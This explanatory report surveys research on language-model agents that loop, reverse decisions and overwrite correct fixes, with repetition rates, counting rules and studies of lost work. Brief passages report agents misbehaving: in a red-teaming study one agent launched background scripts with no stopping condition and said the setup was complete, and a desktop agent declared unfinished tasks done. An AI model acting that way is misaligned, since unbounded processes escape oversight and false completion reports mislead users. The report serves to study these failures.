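# Looping, reversal and undone work in language-model agents that re-decide at every step

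## How step-by-step agents decide, and what counts as a loop, a reversal or undone work

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model repeatedly, gives it tools such as a file editor or a web browser, and lets it choose each action after reading the result of the last one. For example, a user gives a coding agent a bug report and source code, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs tests until it submits a change or reaches its step limit. On long tasks, these agents sometimes repeat an action that produces nothing new, switch back and forth between two approaches, or remove work that was already correct.

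An invented run illustrates all of this. A date parser misreads two-digit years, causing three of the project's tests to fail. The agent edits the parser (fix A) and runs the tests; one still fails. It removes fix A and instead changes the function that calls the parser (fix B), but all three tests fail again. It removes fix B, restores fix A, runs the tests and gets the same single failure. It then removes fix A again to retry fix B, but reaches its step limit before making the change, leaving the source files exactly as they were at the start.

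*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 had to correct how Django, a Python web framework, reads two-digit years in web dates. At step 22 the agent edited the right lines but used the wrong logic. At step 28 it reverted that edit and restructured the parsing. It tried further edits at steps 34 and 42, but these failed because the text to replace was no longer in the file. The patch it submitted changed an unrelated file and kept nothing from the earlier attempts.

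### What happens in one step

*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a small agent for teaching and research whose central loop takes 18 lines of code. On each pass, the scaffold (the software around the model) assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with the name of one tool and the arguments for it. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the call and its output to a record, and starts the next pass. The run ends when the model picks the "finish" action or the scaffold reaches its cap on passes. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, follows the same cycle. Its scaffold appends each tool's output to the prompt, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

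The context is the text that the model reads at a given step. Ark's context holds the standing instructions, the task, any project guidance file, a short summary of which files and searches the agent has already tried, and the four most recent steps in full. If aₜ is the action at step t and oₜ is the observation that comes back, the trajectory so far is hₜ = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ). The scaffold turns hₜ into a context cₜ, and the model draws the next action from a probability distribution that depends on cₜ. *Wink* (2026), a paper on recovery from agents' misbehaviour, conditions the next action on the whole recorded trajectory, which is accurate only while the trajectory still fits into the context.

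Nothing else carries over inside the model, because its weights stay fixed during a run and each request starts from scratch. Codex, by design, resends the conversation with every request. Providers cache the computation for unchanged text at the start of a request, which saves money but adds no information.

The two things that persist outside the model are the scaffold's record and the environment, where an edited file stays edited. An agent may therefore find fix A in a file even when its context has no record of writing it. It is less likely to find out why it wrote the fix, or why it once removed it. Ark's context includes the tool, arguments and output of each recent step, but not the reasoning that preceded the call. Codex does pass earlier reasoning forward, in encrypted form. Whether an agent at step 40 has access to its reasons from step 12 therefore depends partly on how engineers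 designed the scaffold.

An agent's decisions can vary by chance because the model outputs a probability distribution over tokens (words or fragments of words), and the software draws from it. Suppose an agent favours fix A over fix B by 55 to 45 and makes each choice independently of the earlier ones. Two consecutive choices then differ with probability 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 49.5%, and a run with ten such decisions contains four or five switches on average, although the agent's preference never changed. Real agents can usually see their earlier choices, which should make later ones more consistent, but how much has to be measured. Chance is not the only cause of repetition, since the agent that Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran in *DeLoop* still repeated itself under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token.

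The history can also grow too long for the model's context window, which is the maximum number of tokens for one request, input and output combined. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before answering its user. Scaffolds keep the history within the limit by compaction, which replaces older parts with something shorter. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes how this works in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The model summarises its own history, keeping design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details and dropping redundant tool output. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it accessed most recently. Codex replaces its history with a shorter list of items once the token count passes a threshold, and the list includes an encrypted stand-in for the earlier conversation. The scaffold that Chen and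 colleagues used keeps the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and has the model summarise everything in between.

Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction may drop a detail whose importance only becomes clear later. In the invented run, the summary "edited the parser, ran the tests" would omit that fix A had repaired two tests out of three. If two different histories compress to the same context, the model has the same distribution over next actions in both, even if one was going much better. Chen and colleagues found that repetition became more common once compaction began.

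### Loops

Chen and colleagues also supply the most exact definition of a loop. Each step has a signature xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ), where aₜ is the call, oₜ is the observation, and κ removes differences in spacing and argument order. Step t is a loop if xₜ = xᵢ for some earlier step i, however far back. The observations must match byte for byte. In one of their examples, an agent counting clusters of online servers on a grid searches for an unvisited server starting from row 3, column 0, and the tool returns the cell (3, 0). After doing other work, the agent repeats the identical search twice and gets (3, 0) both times. The result could not have changed, because the agent did not mark that server as visited until later in the run.

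A repeated action alone would not be enough to count as a loop, because the repeat may return something new. A programmer who runs the test suite, edits the code and runs the suite again learns something from both runs. This is common in agents too. Among the repeated calls of Chen and colleagues' untrained model, 29.9% returned something new. Other sources define loops differently. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, count every return to a previously executed action as a loop, regardless of the result. OpenHands, an open-source agent framework, flags an agent as stuck only after the same action has returned the same observation four times in a row. Loop counts from these sources are therefore not comparable.

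The byte-for-byte rule also misclassifies some steps. If the agent edits the code, reruns the tests and gets exactly the same failure message, the rule counts this as a loop, even though the agent has learned that its edit did not help. The rule can also miss a pointless rerun, because many test programs print the elapsed time, which makes each output different. It works better for calls that look at something than for calls that change something, because an editor may return the same "file updated" message both times when the agent makes an edit, removes it and makes it again. A safer definition also requires that nothing relevant to the call has changed since the earlier step. The last test run in the invented example is still a loop under this definition, because the code was back to fix A and the result for fix A was already on record.

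### Reversals and undone work

A reversal is a return to an approach or state that the agent had earlier chosen to leave. The approach or state is present at step i, gone at a later step j, and back at a still later step k. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) count reversals by listing the classes and methods in a program after each round of editing and finding those that disappear and then return. They call this pattern a "reimplementation loop", though the agent need not repeat any call, since it can delete a method and later write it again differently. An agent that reads the same unchanged file five times is looping but has not reversed anything. Jiang and colleagues separately count rollbacks, which are code elements that the agent added and later deleted.

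Their set-up limits what we can conclude from these counts. A simulated user asked the agent ten times in a row to refactor (restructure code without changing what it does), never naming a target, and the programs were small and clean to begin with. An agent repeatedly told to make changes will eventually reverse some of them, which is different from wavering over a bug by itself.

Undone work is progress that the agent made and later removed or overwrote, so measuring it requires a standard of progress. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) used the strictest standard available. They saved the code after every step and later ran each distinct version against the benchmark's official tests, which the agent never sees. Work is undone when a failing version replaces a passing one, and the loss is final if the run ends with a failing version. *Dissecting model behavior through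 agent trajectories* (2026) uses a looser measure, the distance between the code and a set of known solutions. In one run, the first edit brought the distance to 0, and the second replaced that edit with code that shared one feature in twelve with the matching solution, for a distance of 0.917. This score can capture partial progress, but it also worsens when an agent switches to a different fix that is equally correct.

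An agent can undo its own work without changing its approach, by repeating a fix it has already made. In another Django run from Kim and colleagues, Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, wrote a patch at step 34 that was identical to the official one. Fourteen steps later it attempted the same fix again, this time replacing a larger block of text, which deleted a neighbouring line that the program needed. Its final submission contained only a script for reproducing the bug.

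Hidden tests and official patches measure an agent's work against information the agent doesn't have. Cim and colleagues point out that some checking after a fix is necessary because the agent cannot see the benchmark's tests and has to rely on its own evidence. An agent that discards a correct fix because it failed a test the agent wrote has moved further from solving the benchmark task, but may still have made a sensible decision given the evidence it had.

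### Going back for a good reason

Returning to an earlier idea is often a normal part of debugging. A programmer drops a hypothesis when a test contradicts it and goes back to an older one when the newer one turns out worse. A return counts as wavering if the programmer has learned nothing relevant to the choice since leaving the earlier idea. In the invented run, the agent's move from fix B back to fix A is normal debugging, because B had left three tests failing and A only one. Its second removal of fix A is wavering, because it had learned nothing new against A or in favour of B.

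Recovering from errors is a normal part of successful runs. *Failure as a Process* (2026), which examines coding agents that work through a command line, found that 71% of successful runs hit at least one error. Successful and failed runs received visible error signals at similar rates, but 92% of the successful runs responded to at least one such signal while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of the failed ones. This suggests that an agent that never turned back would do worse. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), a test in which agents build whole code repositories, found that strong models alternated between editing and testing, while weaker ones alternated between listing folders and reading files, often without editing anything.

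Raw counts of returns are misleading for the same reason. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) converts runs into diagrams of states and counts the moves back to an earlier state. Failed runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, averaged 54.8 such moves, and successful ones averaged 25.3. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, successful runs averaged more, at 9.9 against 6.4 for failed ones. These totals aren't adjusted for run length, and a longer run has more opportunities to return, so even the coding figures are weak evidence of whether returning did harm.

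Liu and colleagues try to sort returns by what preceded them. They expect an agent to locate a bug, patch it and then validate the patch, and they call a move against that order a "strategic backtrack". If the last action before the backtrack failed, they attribute the backtrack to faulty reasoning or tool use; otherwise they treat it as ordinary problem-solving. This rule can identify where the trouble began, but not whether going back was a mistake, since a careful programmer would also go back after a failed patch. They also caution that their counts measure effort and don't by themselves show whether it was useful.

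Returns that are not useful, such as the second removal of fix A, may have several causes. The agent may prefer B whenever A is in place and A whenever B is. It may have lost from its context the result that would have settled the matter. It may repeat itself because earlier actions in the text make similar ones more likely, whatever they achieve. Or it may reopen the whole question at every step because nothing gives an earlier decision any weight.

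Decision theorists call a series of choices sequentially incoherent if together they leave the agent worse off, by its own standards, than another series it could have chosen. Their standard example is the money pump, in which a trader charges such an agent a fee for every swap. A looping agent would instead use up extra steps and tokens, and no trader would profit.

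## Repeated actions recorded in coding, computer-use and other long-running agents

Published repetition rates range from about 1% of steps for one coding agent to 32% for a small model operating a desktop computer. In 2022 Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, an early design for such agents in which a model alternates written reasoning with actions. They reported that the model sometimes kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. In AgentBench, a 2023 set of agent tests, many models used up their permitted turns without finishing the task.

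### Coding agents

In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) labelled 120 runs by hand, 40 from each of three agents, with 2,822 steps in total. RepairAgent worked on bugs from Defects4J, a collection of faults in Java programs. AutoCodeRover and OpenHands worked on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from software projects. About ten of each agent's 40 runs succeeded.

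Bouzenia and Pradel compared each action with the one just before it. They counted a repetition when the two had the same action and parameters, either word for word or in meaning, and the second produced nothing new. Their example is running a test twice without changing the code. The table gives repetitions as a share of consecutive pairs of actions.

| Agent | Mean steps per run | All runs | Successful runs | Failed runs |
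|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 34 | 10.6% | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 6 | 5.6% | 0% | 7.3% |
| OpenHands | 29 | 1.2% | 0.5% | 1.3% |

At these run lengths, RepairAgent repeated itself three or four times in an average run, and OpenHands about once in every three runs. The zero for AutoCodeRover's successful runs is based on only about 40 pairs, because those runs were so short. At the rate seen in its failed runs, 40 pairs would have included about three repetitions.

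The gap between RepairAgent and OpenHands is harder to interpret because the agents differ in model, scaffold and tasks. RepairAgent ran on GPT-3.5, an old model that, according to Bouzenia and Pradel, often makes trivial mistakes. It repeated its reasoning as well as its actions, and 9.2% of its thoughts added nothing to the thought before. Many of these were generic remarks that the last fix had failed and another was needed, with no explanation of the failure.

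Comparing only neighbouring actions misses any repeat with other actions in between. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by counting returns to any earlier action. They also covered far more runs, 4,000 in all, by testing four models in each of two scaffolds (SWE-agent and OpenHands) on the same 500 issues.

In one of these runs, SWE-agent used Devstral-Small, a small open-weight coding model, to fix an issue in Django. It edited the right file in steps 6 to 8, then repeated an edit that failed in steps 9 and 10. It reopened the file, changed a different block and solved the issue, with two of its 15 steps wasted. In another run with the same model, the agent issued 183 text-replacement commands on a single file, and none had succeeded by the time it reached its spending limit.

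The editing tool causes part of the problem because it finds the text to replace by matching it exactly. An edit fails if the agent gets a space wrong or if the same text occurs in several places. If the agent changes one space and tries again, the command is different, so a rule that detects only identical commands could miss a long series of failures.

Liu and colleagues flagged suspicious patterns in a sample of 600 runs and then read the flagged runs. All the waste they confirmed occurred while agents were finding the bug or editing the code. It included reopening the same file, viewing overlapping parts of it and retrying failed edits. None of the patterns flagged during testing turned out to be wasteful.

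To check whether such problems recur, one study reran SWE-agent three times on each of 153 issues where it had cycled between actions, stalled in one phase of the work or skipped a planned phase. On 86 of the issues, the problem recurred in at least two of the three reruns, and all 86 involved cycling. When loops recur this reliably on the same issue, the task or the model is a more likely cause than chance in token sampling.

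Run length is a much cruder indicator. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed runs of OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus on two versions of SWE-bench, counting each thought, action and result as a separate step. Failed runs were longer in every comparison, from 12.6% longer for SWE-agent on the Lite version to 82.5% longer for OpenHands on the Verified version (99 steps against 54).

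A run can grow very long without a single repeated action. In one issue, SymPy, a mathematics library, gave a wrong answer when dividing polynomials. OpenHands misdiagnosed the cause, and its fixes led to one unrelated error after another, each of which it patched with more code. Prometheus started from a similar mistake and reasoned about the resulting errors for several rounds without reconsidering its diagnosis.

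### Desktop, web and text-game agents

A computer-use agent reads screenshots and responds with clicks and keystrokes. Lee and Choi (2026), in *CANDID*, measured how often three small open-weight models repeated their previous action on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B did so on 32.1% of steps, the larger Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on 29.8% and OpenCUA-7B on 7.1%. In one run, the agent kept pressing the paste shortcut even though the clipboard was empty.

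These figures include some useful repeated actions, such as scrolling twice down a long page. Lee and Choi allow for this in their own loop detector, which asks the model to confirm that it is stuck before intervening.

OpenCUA repeated itself least, but it also solved the fewest tasks. With a limit of 50 steps, it solved 27%, compared with 33% and 35% for the Qwen models. It tended to declare tasks finished when they weren't, and an agent that stops early has less time to get stuck. OpenCUA used greedy decoding, while the Qwen models' actions were sampled with some randomness. Randomness alone evidently doesn't prevent repetition, though the models differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect.

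Web agents fall between these figures. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) gives a repetition rate of 21% of actions for a standard agent on WebArena and 19% for one that writes a full plan before it starts, although the planning agent took more steps overall. Both rates would probably be higher if the software didn't stop a run once the agent had repeated an action more than three times on the same page.

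The best counts for games come from short text-based tasks. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) reports on an agent called Jev in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, and in sets of map-reading and cooking tasks. The paper counts a step as repeated only from the third time the agent takes the same action in the same state. Even though this rule ignores the first repeat, Jev had repeated steps in 44 of 134 household tasks, 64 of 100 map tasks and 51 of 100 cooking tasks.

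In a separate test, Jev picked the right tool for a request from a short list in all 200 cases. Each case required only one choice, so the cause of its loops seems to arise over a sequence of steps. But picking from a few documented tools may also be easier than finding a way around a map.

### Loops between agents

Two agents can also keep each other in a loop. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave several agents email accounts, a chat server and their own machines, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. One test consisted of four attempts to trap two agents, Ash and Flux, in a loop. Both ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model.

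A researcher first tried to make Ash loop by asking it to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, but Ash stopped after about three minutes. The researcher then asked Ash to write the time of each check into the file it was monitoring, so that every check would produce a change. Ash gave the job to two background scripts with no stopping condition and said the setup was complete. The scripts would have run indefinitely, but the model itself did not loop.

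In the third attempt, the researcher had Ash start a conversation with Flux. The chat software showed Flux its own earlier messages, and Flux took about six minutes to work out that they didn't come from a second copy of itself. Finally, the researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. That exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

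This exchange is weak evidence of incoherence. The agents were doing what the researcher had asked, and their conversation progressed to designing a protocol for coordinating with each other. Because the messages kept changing, the exchange would not count as a loop under Chen and colleagues' definition. It also used about a twentieth as many tokens as an average OpenHands run in Bouzenia and Pradel's sample, which used about 1.2 million, though the two teams may have counted tokens differently.

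An earlier incident prompted the test. Ash and Flux's owner saw agents replying to each other endlessly and shut Flux down in alarm. It later emerged that a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep the conversation going.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) lists step repetition as a separate category in its taxonomy of failures among cooperating agents. Shapira and colleagues cite the paper for circular exchanges and token-consuming spirals in seven multi-agent frameworks. The category describes a whole run, so its frequency measures how many runs contain repetition, and a run with one repeated step can receive the same label as a run with fifty.

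### Older and newer models

Newer models are not less repetitive in every respect. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) froze agents' runs at points where the history already contained repeated actions, then asked different models for the next action. A sensible agent would notice the repetition and try something else. A separate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged whether each response was faithful to the history.

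The share of responses judged unfaithful fell from 59.1% for Llama-3.1-70B to 43.8% for its successor, Llama-3.3-70B. For Anthropic's models it rose, from 22.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 32.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judge agreed with human labels in only about 76% of a sample of 160 cases, so a ten-point difference between two models may not mean much. Zhang and colleagues selected moments when an agent was already in trouble, so these figures don't measure how often agents repeat actions in ordinary runs.

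In Liu and colleagues' runs, Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest of their four models, had fewer failed edits than the weaker ones but returned to the same files more often. It also ran more tests before submitting a fix. For most of the other agent–model pairs, measures such as the number of loops differed significantly between solved and unsolved issues, but for Claude they mostly did not. Returning to an earlier action had become a much weaker sign that the run was failing, though some of Claude's returns were wasteful.

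The strongest model in the step counts here is Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, so rates for the leading agents of late 2026 could be quite different.

### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

The number of repeated actions counted in a run depends heavily on the counting rule, as an invented eight-step example shows. A web agent searches a shop for laptops. It scrolls down twice, seeing new items each time, then clicks a greyed-out button twice to no effect. It opens a help page, goes back, and runs its original search again, which returns the same list.

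| Source of the rule | What counts as a repeat | Result for the invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Choi | The same action as in the step before, whatever its result | 2 of 8 steps (second scroll, second click) |
| Chen and colleagues | The same call and observation as in any earlier step | 2 of 8 steps (second click, second search) |
| Bouzenia and Pradel | The same action as in the step before, with no new effect | 1 of 7 pairs (the two clicks) |
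| Liu and colleagues | Any return to an earlier action, whatever its result | 3 returns (second scroll, click and search) |
| *Stop Going in Circles* | The third or a later use of an action in the same state | 0 of 8 steps |

Two of these rules give the same rate of 25% while disagreeing about which steps were repeats.

Reported repetition rates depend as much on the unit counted as on the rule for identifying a repeat. Chen and colleagues report the percentage of runs that contain at least one loop, whereas Bouzenia and Pradel report a percentage of action pairs. Suppose an agent repeats itself in 1.2% of pairs, as OpenHands did, and each run has 28 pairs. If the repeats fall at random, about 29% of runs (1 − 0.988²⁸) would contain at least one. In practice repeats tend to cluster, which would lower the percentage of runs affected without changing the percentage of pairs.

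Other researchers identify repeats by judgement, which can catch those that differ in form. *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck* (2025) uses a language model, Kimi-K2, to pick out actions that are identical or functionally equivalent to an earlier one, follow negative feedback, and contribute nothing to the task. An example is an agent that keeps opening a drawer after learning that it is empty.

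In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six human experts reviewed 1,302 web-agent runs and answered whether the agent had looped through actions that made no progress towards the goal. The answer is a yes or no for the whole run and depends on what the reviewer considers progress.

Lù and colleagues also had language models judge whether runs were repetitive, and the results show how unstable an automated count can be. Without seeing the final page, GPT-4o mini found 59.1% of the runs that the experts had marked as repetitive, and 78.1% of its flags were correct. When it also saw a screenshot of the final page, 92.3% of its flags were correct, but it found only 18.5% of the repetitive runs. Dividing the share found by the share correct shows that it flagged 76% as many runs as the experts did without the screenshot and 20% as many with it. The same model answering the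 same question would therefore have reported almost four times as much repetition without the screenshot.

Differences within a study are safer to interpret than differences between studies. Lee and Choi applied one rule to both models on the same benchmark, so their finding that Qwen3-VL-8B repeated its actions more than four times as often as OpenCUA-7B reflects a real difference. The 32.1% and 1.2% figures come from different studies, so they don't show that desktop agents loop 27 times as much as coding agents.

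### Repetition, failure and difficult tasks

In most of these studies, runs with more repetition fail more often. Of the 159 runs in which Jev repeated itself, 135 failed. Difficult tasks could produce both the repetition and the failures, so repetition may not be the cause.

Liu and colleagues used a benchmark that rates each issue by how long a human programmer would need to fix it, from under 15 minutes to more than four hours. For most combinations of agent and model, loop counts and other measures of effort rose with this rating. An agent facing a harder problem has to look in more places, makes more failed attempts and is less likely to succeed.

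Comparing the success rates of runs with and without repetition can mislead if agents repeat themselves more on hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. Agents solve 90% of the easy tasks and repeat themselves in 10% of those runs. They solve 20% of the hard tasks and repeat themselves in 60% of those runs. Suppose also that repetition makes no difference to success among tasks of equal difficulty. Runs with repetition will still succeed only 30% of the time, compared with 68% for the rest, because most runs with repetition are attempts at hard tasks.

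The scaffold can also link repetition to failure. WebArena stops a run after too many identical actions, so some repetition automatically leads to failure, even in runs where the agent might have recovered. Failed runs also tend to be longer, with more chances to loop, because an agent that hasn't solved its task often continues until it reaches its limit. Measuring repetition per step partly corrects for this, but counting runs with at least one loop does not.

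A better comparison would be to run the same agent many times on the same task and check whether the runs with more repetition succeed less often. This would hold task difficulty constant, but an early mistake could still lead to both the loop and the failure. Determining whether repetition causes failure would require breaking the loop in some runs and leaving it alone in others.

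## Correct work that agents later overwrite or remove

Agents sometimes write a correct or nearly correct fix and then overwrite or remove it, but the confirmed cases are a tiny share of all failures. In 3,500 SWE-agent runs, Kim and colleagues identified 97 in which the agent may have spoiled a nearly correct fix. The lost fix exactly matched the official one in only five of these.

Whether such a loss is sequential incoherence depends on whether the agent had evidence that its fix worked.

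### Comparing runs with the official fix

Kim and colleagues analysed 16,758 runs by seven models in three scaffolds: SWE-agent, OpenHands and LiveSWEAgent, which gives the model only a command line. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 Python issues checked by humans, and PolyBench Verified, which has 382 issues in four programming languages.

Each task comes with an official patch, the change the project's developers made. Kim and colleagues used this patch to list the files and functions that needed changing. They then measured what share of those files the agent opened, what share of those functions it read, and what share of those functions it edited. If all three shares were at least half, they classed a failed run as one that reached the right code but changed it wrongly.

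For SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, 914 of 1,607 failures were of this kind. The researchers sorted the failures with an automatic rule based on how many of the official patch's deletions the agent had made at some point, how much of the patch's added text it had written, and how often it had edited the right file.

| Pattern | Runs | Share of the 914 |
|---|---|---|
| Right place, wrong logic | 302 | 33.0% |
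| Three or more edits that did not survive | 266 | 29.1% |
| Wrong function in the right file | 161 | 17.6% |
| Nearly correct edit, later corrupted | 97 | 10.6% |
| Incomplete fix | 72 | 7.9% |
| No recorded edit to the right file | 16 | 1.8% |

Kim and colleagues group the repeated, discarded edits with the corrupted ones as "Coherence Collapse", which makes up 39.7% of the total. They describe it as reaching correct code and then overwriting or thrashing it. This description fits the 97 corrupted edits better than the 266 runs of repeated edits. A run falls into the larger group only if its edits had too little in common with the official patch to fit a closer category, so most of these agents probably never had a correct fix to lose. In the GPT-5 run on two-digit years described earlier, for example, the first edit already used the wrong logic.

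The researchers compared the best intermediate edit from each of the 97 runs with corrupted edits against the official patch. Five were identical apart from spacing, 25 were close, 66 matched in part and one was different. Some of the partial matches may never have worked. The rule for identifying corrupted edits requires only that a close edit occurred, not that a later edit damaged it. One of the timing analyses covers 64 of the 97 runs, perhaps because the others had no identifiable damaging edit.

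It can be hard to tell whether an agent spoiled a complete fix, as in a GPT-5 run on Matplotlib, a plotting library. The official patch changes two lines, one that imports a class and one that checks whether an object belongs to it. The agent changed the import correctly at step 48. At step 70 it changed the check but also added an unwanted reference, and the tests failed. The import change alone would have left the check naming a class that the file no longer imported, although Kim and colleagues write that this change would have been enough. The agent therefore made a mistake while finishing a partial fix rather than undoing a complete one.

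### A correct fix destroyed 14 steps later

The clearest example of lost work is the second Django run described earlier, in which Qwen3-32B wrote the official fix and then broke it. Django attached a maximum-length check to text fields even when they had no maximum length. The official patch adds one condition so that Django attaches the check only when a maximum exists.

The agent first made this fix at step 34. When it repeated the fix at step 48, it deleted the line that stores a field's collation, the rule a database uses to compare and sort text. Without that line, Django could no longer set up text fields properly.

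Making the same fix twice suggests that the agent had lost track of the first one, but the agent could also have been reacting to a test that failed for another reason. Kim and colleagues attribute corrupted fixes to "overconfident refinement", but their measurements cannot establish this. The researchers compared the text of the agent's edits with the official patch, and did not record whether the agent had seen the earlier version pass a test. The step-34 patch passed the benchmark's tests, but the researchers ran those afterwards, so the agent never saw the results.

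### What recovering five fixes proves

Kim and colleagues proposed saving a copy of the code, called a checkpoint, whenever an edit passes the tests, so that a later mistake cannot destroy the working version. They rebuilt the five exact fixes and submitted them to the benchmark, and all five passed.

This result was almost guaranteed, because the benchmark's tests accept the official patch and these five patches were identical to it. The researchers didn't rerun any agent with checkpoints in place. They used the official patch to choose which edits to recover, whereas a working agent would have to rely on whatever tests it had. They estimate that testing after every relevant edit could multiply the number of test runs by 10 to 40.

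Even if the five were a random sample of lost fixes, five successes out of five would be compatible with a true recovery rate as low as 55%. The possible gain is also small. The five runs are 0.3% of SWE-agent's 1,607 failures on this benchmark, and recovering all 30 exact and close matches would fix 1.9% of them.

A larger test of a similar idea found little benefit. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, replayed about 6,000 runs by eight open-weight models and scored the intermediate patches with hidden tests. One of their rules restores the last patch that passed the agent's own tests if the agent later changed it and had no passing test run afterwards. For Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, a simpler relative of SWE-agent, this rule raised the share of solved issues by at most 0.4 percentage points. An earlier estimate of 1.3 points came largely from a scoring error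 that treated some final patches as empty.

One reason for the small gain is that this agent rarely changed a patch after it had passed a test. It ran 18 more commands on average after the first pass, mostly for further tests and cleanup, but in 80–87% of these runs it submitted the patch it already had. When it did change the patch, the result was a net gain of about 12 solved issues per 100 changed patches, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash's changes led to a net loss of about 20 per 100.

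Yang and colleagues also provide the best evidence on how much an agent can learn from its own tests. Hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs where the agent's tests had passed, so a pass is useful but unreliable evidence that the work is correct. Qwen3.6-27B seems to give passing tests too little weight. When the researchers asked the model at its first passing test whether to submit, it answered yes in only 6–7% of 439 cases. Its patch was already correct in 61–72% of the cases where it carried on.

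### Whether long runs cause the losses

Kim and colleagues found that long failed runs were no more likely than short ones to contain a corrupted fix, which suggests that long contexts don't make agents more likely to damage good code. Among the 914 failures, the agent had corrupted a nearly correct edit in 10–11% of both short and long runs, and the rank correlation between this corruption and run length was 0.001, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The damaging edit also tended to come soon after the good one, with a median gap of six steps.

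This is evidence against context length being the main cause of corrupted fixes, but it doesn't rule out lost memory. The researchers measured length in steps, but one long test output can fill more of the context than many short commands. They also did not check whether the good edit was still in the context when the agent damaged it. A scaffold that keeps only the last four steps in full, as Ark does, could lose the details of an edit within six steps.

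Repeated, discarded edits were more common in longer runs. They made up 10.5% of failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 52.9% in the longest, with a correlation of 0.34. Long contexts could contribute to this, but repeated failed edits could also make runs longer. Part of the correlation also comes from how the category is defined, because a run needs at least three edits to qualify and short runs have less room for them.

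The categories are approximate. Kim and colleagues chose the rule's cut-offs after one person had inspected 50 runs, and modest changes to those cut-offs moved the share of Coherence Collapse between 36% and 56%. A second author labelled 100 failures without seeing the rule's labels. The two sets of labels matched for 90% of the failures when using three broad categories and for 77% when using the full set. In every disagreement at the broad level, the second author labelled the run Coherence Collapse and the rule did not.

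The classification covers only SWE-agent, so another scaffold could produce a different mix. On PolyBench, Coherence Collapse accounted for 32.3% of the same agent's 455 comparable failures. The method can also miss lost work when an agent writes and then deletes a correct fix that looks nothing like the official one.

### Old test results attached to new code

An agent can also overwrite a correct fix because it is reading the wrong evidence. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) tested this on short Python functions with two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. For each of 27 tasks, they saved one wrong version and one correct version. They then gave the model the correct version with one of five reports and asked for a revision, but allowed it to return the code unchanged.

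In this experiment, a trace is a test report that gives the number of tests passed and details of up to three failures. The outdated trace came from the wrong version of the function, but the prompt presented it as a report on the current code. The table shows how often each model broke the correct version in 135 attempts, five per task.

| Report supplied with the correct code | 7B model | 14B model |
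|---|---|---|
| Current pass or fail result | 0 | 4 |
| Current trace | 5 | 4 |
| No test information | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral text as long as the outdated trace | 2 | 17 |
| Outdated trace | 12 | 34 |

The 14B model broke 25% of the correct functions when it saw an outdated trace and 3% when it saw a current one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 9 to 37 percentage points, which is wide partly because the 34 losses came from only 12 tasks. In all five of the 7B model's losses with a current trace, the model replied that the job was done and gave no code, which counted as a failure.

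One task involved a Caesar cipher, which encodes a message by moving each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The wrong version moved letters by 12 places and the correct version by 4. After reading the old failure report, the 7B model changed 4 back to 12 in all five attempts.

The outdated trace may not account for all the damage. The 14B model broke 17 functions when given irrelevant text of the same length, a result not statistically different from that with the outdated trace after correction for multiple comparisons. The model rewrote the code in 78% of attempts with the irrelevant text, compared with 47% with a current trace. An accurate report of passing tests seems to have protected correct code partly by discouraging changes of any kind.

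A model that revises code after reading a failure report is responding sensibly to what it has been told, so unstable preferences are not needed to explain the loss of correct work here. Something similar could happen in an ordinary run if an old test result stays in the context after the agent edits the code, but Gao and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. They also used models much smaller than today's leading ones.

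Even with accurate information, the model sometimes broke correct programs. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues made the 7B model revise its code three times, whether or not it needed changing. With current traces, 82.0% of programs were correct after the first revision and 67.3% after the second. By the end, 85.3% had been correct at some point, but only 69.3% still were. The model had evidence that many of these programs worked, but the procedure didn't let it stop revising.

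### Repairing code that already works

Whether another round of repair is worthwhile depends on how often the model fixes wrong code, how often it breaks correct code, and how much of the code is correct already. Gao and colleagues write the expected change in the share of correct programs as

(1 − q)α − qβ

where q is the share that are correct before the revision, α is the probability of repairing a wrong program and β is the probability of breaking a correct one. Another revision does more harm than good on average when q is greater than α / (α + β).

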